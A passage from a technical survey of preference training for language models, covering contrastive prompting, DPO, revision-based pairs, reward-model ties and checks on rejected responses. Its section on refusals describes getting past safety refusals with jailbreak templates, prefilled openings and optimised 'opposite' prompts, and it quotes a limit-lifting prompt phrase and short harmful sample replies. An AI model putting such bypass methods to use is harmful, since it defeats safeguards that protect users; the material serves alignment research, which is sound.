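| RLAIF | 7B | 35.4 | 42.1 | 25.9% | 96.7% |
| Context distillation | 7B | 34.1 | 26.5 | 20.0% | 91.7% |
| RLCD | 7B | 118.0 | 66.5 | 11.0% | 66.4% |
| RLAIF | 30B | 84.7 | 78.1 | 22.1% | 93.3% |
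| RLCD | 30B | 108.3 | 73.3 | 21.3% | 91.2% |

With 7B data, RLCD's helpful responses were more than three times as long as RLAIF's, but much of the gap arose because RLAIF cut the untrained model's average length by more than half. RLCD's responses were about 50% longer than the untrained model's. Context distillation imitates the same chosen responses that RLCD used, so its average of 34 tokens is a rough guide to their length. RLCD's own responses were much longer than that, much as the model in the bold-section experiment went far beyond its examples.

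Some of the extra length was useful. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the context-distilled model answered "The light bulb." RLCD's model added the phonograph and the motion picture camera, gave dates, and described how electric light changed daily life. It also returned to the light bulb several times and credited Edison with the video camera. GPT-4 and human raters strongly preferred RLCD's helpful responses when a 7B model generated the preference data, so at least some of the gain is probably real. It is unknown how much of the gain would remain if the compared responses were the same length.

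Yang and colleagues attribute the repetition on harmlessness to refusals, often correct ones, in similar words. This makes it less worrying than it looks, since many users sending dangerous requests can get the same refusal without any loss, and the variety returned almost to normal with 30B data. It would be a fault if the model gave the same opening to harmless requests, but the measure can't detect this. The training pairs were as varied as RLAIF's (21.5% distinct words against 21.3%), so the repetition probably arose when training amplified a phrase that was only somewhat more common among the chosen responses.

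### Editing one response into the other

A developer can write one response and edit it, rather than sample two separate responses and hope that they differ mainly in quality. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) call their version Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The model in training answers a request, and that answer becomes the rejected response. A stronger model then makes it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen response without a judge comparing the two.

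In one example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct says that two are in Paris. GPT-4-turbo's revision keeps the outline of the answer and corrects the number to three, but it also adds a remark about Paris as a "culinary capital". Even a revision meant to be minimal can therefore introduce a new stylistic habit.

To measure what the editing contributes, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four sets of pairs from the same 32,000 requests:

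- CLAIR's revisions.
- Two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ranked by GPT-4-turbo.
- Two answers from other models, already ranked in a public dataset.
- A fresh answer from GPT-4-turbo, preferred to Llama's own answer.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set, with plain DPO and with a modified loss called APO-zero. The table shows the change in its score on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers, at the best of 18 checkpoints. Its score before training was 41.45. Word overlap is the number of tokens that appear in both responses, as a percentage of those that appear in either.

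| Pairs | Word overlap | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over original (CLAIR) | 43.1% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Llama's own answers, ranked | 39.1% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Other models' answers, ranked | 18.1% | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| GPT-4-turbo's fresh answer over Llama's | 24.4% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The comparison between the top and bottom rows is the best evidence for matching. In both, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses and Llama wrote the rejected ones, yet with either loss, training helped when GPT-4-turbo had revised Llama's answers and did harm when it had written fresh ones. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that training picks up any difference between the two responses, and that fewer of the differences between separately written answers have to do with quality.

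CLAIR's lead over ranked pairs of Llama's own answers is less certain. On a later version of the test, training with APO-zero gained 5.95 points with CLAIR and 5.35 with the ranked pairs, and on AlpacaEval 2 the ranked pairs gave the best result. With plain DPO, CLAIR was clearly worse than the ranked pairs on the first version of the test.

APO-zero avoids a weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses from the DPO loss, each multiplied by $\beta$, the new loss is

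$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

It starts at zero. If both responses become extremely unlikely, it returns to zero, so driving both probabilities down achieves nothing.

### Teaching the reward model to ignore a difference

Editing reduces irrelevant differences between the two responses, but the training data still doesn't mark the remaining ones as irrelevant. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds pairs labelled as ties to teach the reward model that such differences don't matter. Its method, Crome, first has a language model list the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy. The language model then rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse, which produces ordinary preference pairs much like CLAIR's.

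For the ties, Crome takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so any difference between them in length, tone or format is now irrelevant. If $\Delta$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's, the loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal. In the apology example, a reward model that gave 2.94 points for apologising would have a loss of 1.52 on a tie where only one answer apologised, so training would reduce those points even if the developer didn't know that apologies were the problem. However, the reward model could learn to score all irrelevant answers alike and still reward apologies in relevant ones.

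Srivastava and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. For a Gemma-2-9B model that compares responses side by side, average accuracy was 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with *RRM*'s method and 87.8% with Crome. Most of Crome's lead over *RRM* came from questions about safety and reasoning. Crome did worse than *RRM* on difficult chat questions in three of six configurations. It did better than *RRM* on 21 of 23 tests that altered the text without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it. Versions with ties were more robust than a version with only the rewritten preference pairs.

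The Crome paper used its reward models to choose among finished responses, not to train a language model, so its results don't show whether the ties would prevent habits like RLCD's "Sorry". Adding such ties to contrastive prompting would take little work, since a developer already has the two responses and needs only an unrelated request to pair with them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues take the opposite approach, which requires knowing which feature is unwanted. They add pairs in which the rejected response has more of that feature. This modestly lowered the reward models' average disagreement with people, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

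### When the responses are too similar

When a developer uses DPO, making the two responses in a pair more alike risks lowering the probability of the chosen response. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls such a fall during preference training likelihood displacement. The fall is harmless if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, but in the paper's simplest experiments it often went to responses with the opposite meaning. Training OLMo-1B on a single question to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

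The reason lies in how a language model chooses its next word. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, every token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$, and the token's raw score is the inner product of the two. DPO widens the gap between two tokens' scores by moving $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, which changes every other token's score as well, by an amount proportional to

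$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}} \rangle$$

Subtracting two similar vectors cancels most of what they have in common, here the negative meaning, and leaves their differences. In the invented example below, the first coordinate is how negative a word is and the second is how plain it is. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(-1, 1)$, so adding it to $h$ makes the model plainer and less negative.

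| Token | Vector | Change in raw score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | +2 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The training succeeds by DPO's standard, because "No" goes from about 5 times as likely as "Never" to about 39 times as likely, even though the most likely answer is now "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the same analysis. If $H^+$ is the sum of the vectors $h$ at every position of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

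$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

The first term measures how much pushing the rejected response down also pushes the chosen one down, which happens to the extent that their vectors point the same way. The second term measures how much the chosen response's own half of the update pushes it up. A high score therefore predicts that the chosen response will become less likely.

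They tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict the loss. So the two responses in a pair can share most of their words, as CLAIR's are meant to, without having the kind of similarity that causes displacement.

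In the most serious case, training meant only to increase refusals reduced them. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe request in a set. They marked refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to rank the responses when both were of the same kind. In over 70% of pairs, both were refusals. DPO training on these pairs cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

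Their remedy is to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores. They first divide the score by length, because otherwise it tends to be high whenever the rejected response is the longer one. Training on the filtered pairs raised the refusal rate above its starting point. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again. The pairs with low scores tended to contain one refusal and one harmful answer. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented the fall, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

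Discarding 85% to 95% of a dataset is wasteful, and displacement isn't always harmful. Razin and colleagues themselves suggest that it is often benign in general instruction following, where many responses are acceptable. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against throwing difficult pairs away. In its tests of Llama-3-8B on a general dataset, plain DPO scored 9.37 and 16.77 on two measures of alignment, and adding a supervised loss to limit displacement lowered the scores to 4.25 and 8.45. The danger is greater when few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as one reason DPO tends to harm mathematical reasoning, and the same reason applies equally to refusing a dangerous request.

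### How closely to match a pair

The advice to match the two responses and the warning against similar pairs concern different kinds of similarity. CLAIR is designed to keep wording and structure constant while the quality changes. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, both responses refused in most pairs, so they did not differ in the attribute being trained. A developer should therefore match length, format, tone and opening words as closely as possible, but keep a clear difference in the attribute being trained. For harmlessness, that means pairing a refusal with a compliant answer of similar style and length, and dropping pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply.

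Contrastive prompts should produce such pairs more often than two samples from one prompt, if the model obeys the negative prompt. They don't make the two responses match in style, so the developer may have to edit the responses afterwards. In the example with the apology, moving the apology to the other response in half of the pairs would make it useless as a predictor. Moving it in 28% of the pairs would be enough to make it no more predictive than the principle.

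How similar the two responses in a pair can safely be depends on the training method. RLCD trains a separate reward model, which can learn from a subtle difference without directly changing the probability of either response. With DPO, similar pairs need a loss such as APO-zero, or at least monitoring of the chosen responses' probability during training.

A developer who uses a reward model can also test whether it relies on surface cues before reinforcement learning begins. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a test that rewrites only the style of the chosen response, then measures how much the gap between its reward and the rejected response's reward moves and whether the gap changes sign. If deleting "Sorry" reverses the reward model's preference, the pairs need more editing.

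## When the negative prompt produces unrealistic outputs

A negative prompt works best when it makes a model fail in the ways it really fails. Suppose a user who feels better asks whether to stop taking a prescribed drug, and suppose the model's usual fault with such questions is to agree too readily ("You know your body best"). A developer who adds an instruction to answer harmfully might get something else:

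- A refusal: the model ignores the instruction and advises the user to ask a doctor, so both responses in the pair are acceptable.
- A caricature: the model tells the user to flush the pills and laugh at the doctor, which it would never write to a real user.
- A mismatched error: the model invents a dangerous dose, which is a believable mistake but not the one it makes unprompted.

Refusals lower label accuracy because neither response is clearly worse. Pairs with caricatures or mismatched errors are nearly all labeled correctly, so label accuracy can be very high while the model learns the wrong thing from them.

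### Refusals

RLCD's LLaMA models were unlikely to refuse, because a base model treats the tag "(harmful response)" as a description of the text that follows. Since 2023, developers have trained most assistants to refuse requests for harmful content, and a negative prompt is such a request. A model that answers the drug question carelessly under the neutral prompt may even respond to the word "harmful" with a careful warning, which makes the rejected response better than what users normally get.

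*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* argues that even an aligned model should benefit from DLMA, because the rejected response only has to be less safe than the chosen one, not dangerous. To test this, Aiwei Liu and colleagues applied DLMA three times, each time starting from the previous round's model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, each new model's win rate against the previous one exceeded its loss rate by 47 percentage points in the first round, 10 in the second and 3 in the third. Ties rose from 37% to 61%.

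The later pairs may have been too similar for the model to learn much from them, or the model may have had little harmful behaviour left to remove. The test also began with a Llama2-7B trained only to follow instructions. The test shows that DLMA can improve a model it has already aligned, which is easier than improving a commercial assistant with extensive refusal training.

Requiring only that one response be better than the other, as DLMA does, is also riskier for DPO than for a reward model. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, most pairs contained two refusals, one better than the other, yet training with DPO cut the model's refusal rate by more than half.

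A developer can try to get past the refusals. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on an open model, used jailbreak templates to induce some of its rejected responses to harmful requests. It got the rest by sending requests directly and keeping the answers that a moderation classifier flagged as harmful. Five open models wrote the candidate responses, so a request could still get a harmful answer if one model refused it.

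The refusing model itself may also be able to give compliant answers. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) finds that when models wrongly refuse harmless requests, words leading to a proper answer are still among the candidates for the next token, although the models don't choose them. If the same is true when models refuse negative prompts, drawing more samples or setting the first few words of the response might be enough to get a compliant answer. But refusals of harmful requests may be harder to get past.

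Another option is to optimise the negative prompt instead of writing it. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2026) does this with "soft" prompts, sequences of vectors that needn't correspond to words. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had a model without safety training answer 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions, each under a safe prompt, an opposite prompt and no prompt. They then adjusted the vectors of the opposite prompt to make the recorded harmful answers more likely and the recorded refusals less likely, while preserving normal answers to the safe instructions. They optimised a safe prompt in the reverse direction.

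The resulting method, adversarial contrastive decoding (ACD), doesn't train the model. It uses both prompts each time the model chooses a token $z$, and replaces the token's raw score with

$$\ell_+(z) - \alpha\,\ell_-(z)$$

where $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the scores under the safe and opposite prompts and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. The table shows the share of harmless responses on five sets of 100 harmful requests, averaged over seven models and for two of them separately.

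| Decoding method | Seven models | Bloom-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompt only | 0.714 | 0.416 | 0.922 |
| Safe prompt against no prompt | 0.854 | 0.602 | 0.976 |
| Safe prompt against handwritten opposite | 0.844 | 0.562 | 0.972 |
| ACD, both prompts optimised | 0.924 | 0.756 | 0.972 |

The handwritten opposite prompt did no better than using no system prompt on the negative side, which suggests that writing a useful opposite is hard. The optimised prompts did much better on average, though the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement. On Vicuna-13B, which Zhang and colleagues classify as strongly aligned, all three contrasts gave about the same result.

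ACD's opposite prompt could also generate rejected responses for training, although these results don't cover that use. The prompt would probably reduce refusals, but the failures wouldn't necessarily be realistic, because it was optimised on harmful answers from a different model. A developer could instead optimise the prompt on a few hundred of the model's own unprompted failures.

### Caricatures

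An assistant that agrees to behave badly may still do so unconvincingly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models of that year to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each prompt described the model as an expert actor and included a character profile and a scene. A judge model then deducted points for anything out of character.

The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed characters and the egoists, so models already had trouble with selfishness, even without real malice. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help.

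In one scene, Maeve and Erawan, two strategic and manipulative rulers from a fantasy novel, meet. Claude Opus 4.1 turned their encounter into a shouting match with insults and physical threats. GLM-4.6, which scored highest on villains, wrote a guarded exchange in which each probed the other for weaknesses. Yi and colleagues describe replacing manipulation with open aggression as a common failure.

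The scores for individual traits partly support this. Among villains, characters described as deceitful lost more points (3.54 on average) than cruel ones (3.33). But the few loyal villains lost the most (3.74), so the difficulty isn't limited to traits that safety training discourages.

Yi and colleagues attribute models' poor role-play of villains to safety training, and the Claude models did rank lower on villains than in general conversation. However, every model on their leaderboard was a finished assistant, so the study can't separate the effect of safety training from other causes. Villains also make up only 2.6% of characters in the fiction the study drew on, and may be harder to play.

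In contrastive prompting, then, a model asked for harmful advice may write something crude, whereas real harmful advice often sounds reasonable. In the drug question, for example, "You know your body best" is dangerous because it is friendly. A negative prompt also gives a model far less detail than a character profile and a scene do.

A response generated under a negative prompt can also repeat phrases from the prompt that ordinary answers would rarely contain. One of DLMA's negative prompts includes the phrase "you are able to generate any kind of content". When a user asked how to embarrass someone, the response under a negative prompt began "By generating content that embarrasses them in front of others". Another rejected response, to a user who wanted to break up a marriage, included "as an AI I am able to generate content".

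This kind of leak raises DLMA's log-ratio score. The two pairs scored 50.2 and 29.9, enough to give both a starting weight above 0.99 in DLMA's loss. The score was low, as it should be, for a pair whose labels were reversed. Asked for the easiest way to make someone cry, the model suggested a cruel lie under the positive prompt and cutting onions under the negative one. That pair scored −6.0, which gives it a weight of about 0.23.

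### A response the model would almost never give

We can measure how unrealistic a rejected response is by comparing its log-probability under the negative and neutral prompts. Suppose a 100-token response has a log-probability of −80 under the negative prompt and −140 under the neutral one. The gap of 60 means the response is $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$, times less likely without the negative instruction. The −140 alone wouldn't show that the response is unrealistic, since any particular 100-token text is improbable. If all responses of this kind had such a gap, the model would produce one of them less than once in $10^{26}$ ordinary answers.

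DPO still gives the pair the same starting weight as any other. It can reduce the loss by lowering the response's log-probability from −140 to −160, which makes no direct difference to users. Training on the pair helps only if it also makes the model's real failures less likely.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, use a simplified model of DPO that shows when this happens. Each response has a vector of features $\phi(x,y)$, and training changes its log-probability by $v^\top\phi(x,y)$, apart from a constant that is the same for all responses to a request. Each pair moves $v$ in the direction

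$$\delta = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$$

A rejected response therefore affects every other response that shares its features. In the invented example below, the features are harmfulness and hostility. The chosen response is 0 on both, and training continues until the log-ratio margin is 20. The last two columns show how much each response's log-probability changes relative to the chosen response's.

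| Response | Features | Rejected response is a caricature | Rejected response is plain harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caricature | (1, 3) | −20 | −20 |
| Plain harmful advice | (1, 0) | −2 | −20 |
| Harmful advice in a warm tone | (1, −1) | +4 | −20 |

Training on the caricature mostly teaches the model not to be hostile. Plain harmful advice becomes only somewhat less likely, and warm harmful advice becomes more likely relative to the chosen response. With more realistic rejected responses, hostile, plain, and warm harmful advice all become much less likely. This is the surface-cue problem again, but the cue comes from how the model acts out the negative prompt, so matching the wording of the two prompts wouldn't remove it.

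The example depends on hostility being a large, separate feature. If the model represents all harmful advice similarly, whatever its tone, a caricature would work almost as well as a realistic failure. There is some evidence of such shared representations. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes prompting a model to adopt harmful and harmless personas and recording its internal activations. The main direction of variation separated the two groups of personas, and it also detected deception or sycophancy fairly well in several datasets that were not used to find it. However, at least one of those datasets was itself role-play, which makes the transfer less impressive.

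Detectors trained on synthetic text can also work on real text. In a workshop talk that the ICML conference lists as *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, researchers report training probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise conversations in which serious harm is possible. They trained the probes on synthetic data, and the probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on real data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, this tests only whether probes can recognise risky situations. Even if a model represents prompted and natural failures similarly, preference training on the prompted ones might not reduce the natural ones. Neither these detector studies nor the one on villains trained a model on preference pairs.

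Cai and colleagues' results suggest that improbable rejected responses can be useful. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming problems. GPT-4o wrote the chosen solutions, and every rejected solution failed at least one test. The runs differed only in the rejected solutions, which came from models of various sizes. The less probable a source's solutions were under the model being trained, the better that model performed afterwards. For the 7B model, the correlation between probability and performance was −0.97.

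Less probable solutions mostly came from weaker models, so Cai and colleagues also ran a version in which all the rejected solutions came from the same model. A 1.5B model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and they used either the more likely or the less likely ones as rejected responses when training a 14B model. They kept only problems where the more likely and less likely solutions passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. The 14B model solved 63.14% of test problems when the rejected solutions were the less likely ones and 61.88% when they were the more likely ones.

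They explain this with a task that asks for the largest number in a list. A nearly correct solution might return the largest number but never anything below zero, and it shares so many features with the correct solution that it provides little contrast. A solution that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one in the way that matters. This is a good reason not to require that negative examples show the model's most likely failures. But if the model's actual bug is that it never returns a negative number, training against solutions that return the smallest number may not fix it.

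Low probability alone didn't make rejected solutions useful for training. When Cai and colleagues replaced them with gibberish of equal length, three of the four model sizes performed about as well as they did with ordinary supervised training on the chosen solutions. Real solutions to the wrong problems worked better than gibberish at every size, by up to 1.28 percentage points. Even shuffled code tokens worked slightly better than gibberish, so the rejected text apparently has to resemble an attempt at the task.

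None of these solutions came from a negative prompt. Even the least likely of eight ordinary samples is a model's attempt at a correct solution, and may not come close to a gap of 60. The finding also applies only to rejected responses, since Li and colleagues reported damage from improbable chosen responses.

### How bad the errors should be

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of deliberately bad responses in *SeaPO*. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrite good answers from UltraFeedback to include errors, then used KTO to train the same model with the originals as good examples and the rewrites as bad ones. KTO resembles DPO but doesn't need paired examples. The table shows the average of seven benchmark scores and a larger model's rating of the bad answers.

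| Bad answers | Rating of bad answers | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 64.3 |
| UltraFeedback's own | 6.87 | 65.7 |
| Minor errors added | 7.30 | 66.4 |
| Moderate errors added | 7.05 | 67.4 |
| Major errors added | 6.51 | 68.5 |
| Almost entirely wrong | 3.46 | 64.4 |

Answers with deliberate errors were more useful as negatives than UltraFeedback's rejected answers, which came from ordinary sampling and were sometimes as good as the chosen ones. The gain grew with the number of errors, then disappeared when almost everything was wrong. That fits the argument against caricatured negatives, although these answers were wrong rather than villainous. DPO also scored higher with the added errors than with the original rejected answers (69.4 against 64.8).

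The results behind these averages varied widely between tests. TruthfulQA supplies two of the seven scores and accounts for nearly three quarters of the gain from major errors, while the score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell slightly. Rao and colleagues also started from a good answer and damaged it, much as CLAIR starts from an ordinary answer and improves it, so most of each bad answer was text that a model might really write. A response written from scratch under a negative prompt has no original answer to keep it realistic.

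### Errors of the wrong kind

Rao and colleagues also tested whether the type of error matters. They asked for faulty logic, incorrect facts or calculations, or invented information (hallucination), and trained on each type separately.

| Type of error added | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 |
| Logic | 54.5 | 71.8 | 59.5 |
| Incorrect facts or calculations | 54.7 | 69.6 | 57.8 |
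| Hallucination | 53.7 | 74.4 | 60.8 |
| All three, mixed | 56.5 | 75.4 | 60.2 |

They conclude, on weak evidence, that training on a task's most frequent type of error improves that task. Training on hallucinations gave the best single-type result on TruthfulQA, but only by 1.3 points, and on GSM8K it also did better than training on either of the two types that supposedly suit mathematics. Answers with hallucinations were often noticeably shorter, so length may also have affected the results. Training on an error type that didn't match the task did little harm in this experiment.

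Mismatches can matter more when the training signal targets individual tokens. For example, RLCSD's least similar wrong hints gave the wrong sign about half the time. Mixing error types is a sensible precaution in both settings. The mixture had the highest average across all seven benchmark scores of the five rows in the table, at 70.2.

Other developers plan the mixture in advance. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) covers models that extract shared, distinct and conflicting points from pairs of narratives. Its rejected responses come from a weaker model where possible, and the developers fixed the proportions of missing, extra and substituted items. Substitutions had the largest share because they keep the number of items constant, so a model can't identify the better response by its length. When the weaker model made no suitable error, the developers slightly changed the correct answer,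 using a wrong item from the same narratives to keep the mistake plausible.

Naturally occurring failures aren't always better data than generated ones. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026), which aimed to train a model to give mental health support, first used summaries of downvoted Reddit comments as the rejected responses. But the votes often reflected how much attention a comment got instead of whether it was relevant. GPT-4.1 then wrote the rejected responses instead, using 11 strategies from research on harmful support, including emotional invalidation and misguided positivity. Asking for a failure like "misguided positivity" is less likely to produce a caricature than asking for a "harmful" reply, because well-meaning people and models do make that mistake.

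When failures are common enough, a developer can collect them without a negative prompt. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four ordinary responses to each request and having a judge choose the best and the worst. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of four is on average 2.06 units better than the worst. If the judge's errors are as large as the variation in quality, the gap between its choices still averages about 1.46, which is larger than three of the four corrected separations for RLCD.

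This approach takes many requests when failures are rare. If 1% of ordinary answers are harmful, sampling four answers per request produces at least one harmful answer for only 3.9% of requests, so collecting 10,000 pairs with a harmful rejected response would take about 254,000 requests. A negative prompt is most valuable when failures are rare, but that is also when a developer has the fewest real failures to compare with the prompt's output.

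### Checks before training

The refusal rate for the negative prompt is the easiest thing to measure, and a developer can drop pairs in which both responses refuse. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" will miss refusals worded differently. It will also miss answers like the one about onions, which accept the request and then say something harmless. A low refusal rate doesn't show that the responses are realistic, because a model playing an exaggerated villain never refuses.

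To find caricatures, a developer can compare the log-probability per token of rejected responses under the neutral prompt with that of ordinary answers to the same requests, then check which tokens account for the gap. If 45 of the 60 units come from the first ten tokens, such as a gleeful opening, the other 90 tokens may be close to what the model would normally write, and removing the opening might be enough. But keeping only the most likely rejected responses would favour pairs with nothing wrong on the rejected side, because refusals and good answers also have high probabilities under the neutral prompt. The programming results are another reason not to set a strict probability limit.

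A judge can remove pairs in which the rejected response isn't worse. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* sets a minimum score for the chosen response and a minimum gap between the two responses' scores for safety data, and excludes pairs if one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Filtering with a judge can raise the share of caricatures in the remaining pairs, because obvious villainy is easier to recognise than a subtle failure. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pairs contain a caricature, 300 contain a subtle failure and 400 contain no real difference. If the judge keeps 95%, 50% and 5% of these groups, the share of pairs with a caricature rises from 30% to 63%.

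A probe may find harmful training data that a judge misses. Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined a case in which DPO training made OLMo 2 7B comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the data a probe flagged and retraining reduced this behaviour by 63%, more than filtering with a judge did. Using a probe this way requires knowing what behaviour to look for, and in this case the model had already shown the behaviour.

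A developer who has some natural failures can test whether a classifier distinguishes them from prompted ones. Accuracy near 50% on new examples suggests that the two are similar, while accuracy near 100% shows that they differ in some way. The difference may be trivial, such as a phrase leaked from the prompt, so it helps to remove leaks first. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a filter of this kind for synthetic examples of a model pretending to accept its training, calibrated so that it flagged none of 500 real responses. The classifier can't show whether a remaining difference would affect training, and low accuracy may only mean that it had too few examples. At a failure rate of 1%, collecting 200 natural failures takes about 20,000 samples.

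Human-labelled pairs of ordinary responses can show whether a reward model trained on prompted pairs also works on realistic ones. If it ranks 95% of new prompted pairs correctly but only 55% of the human-labelled ones, it may have learned to recognise exaggerated bad responses. A low score isn't conclusive, though, since RLCD's harmlessness reward model barely beat chance on such pairs, and training with it still produced a less harmful assistant.

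The most direct check is to do a small training run and count failures under the neutral prompt. If failures are rare, this takes a large sample. A developer would need about 4,700 test requests for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, and someone would still have to recognise the subtle failures among the answers.
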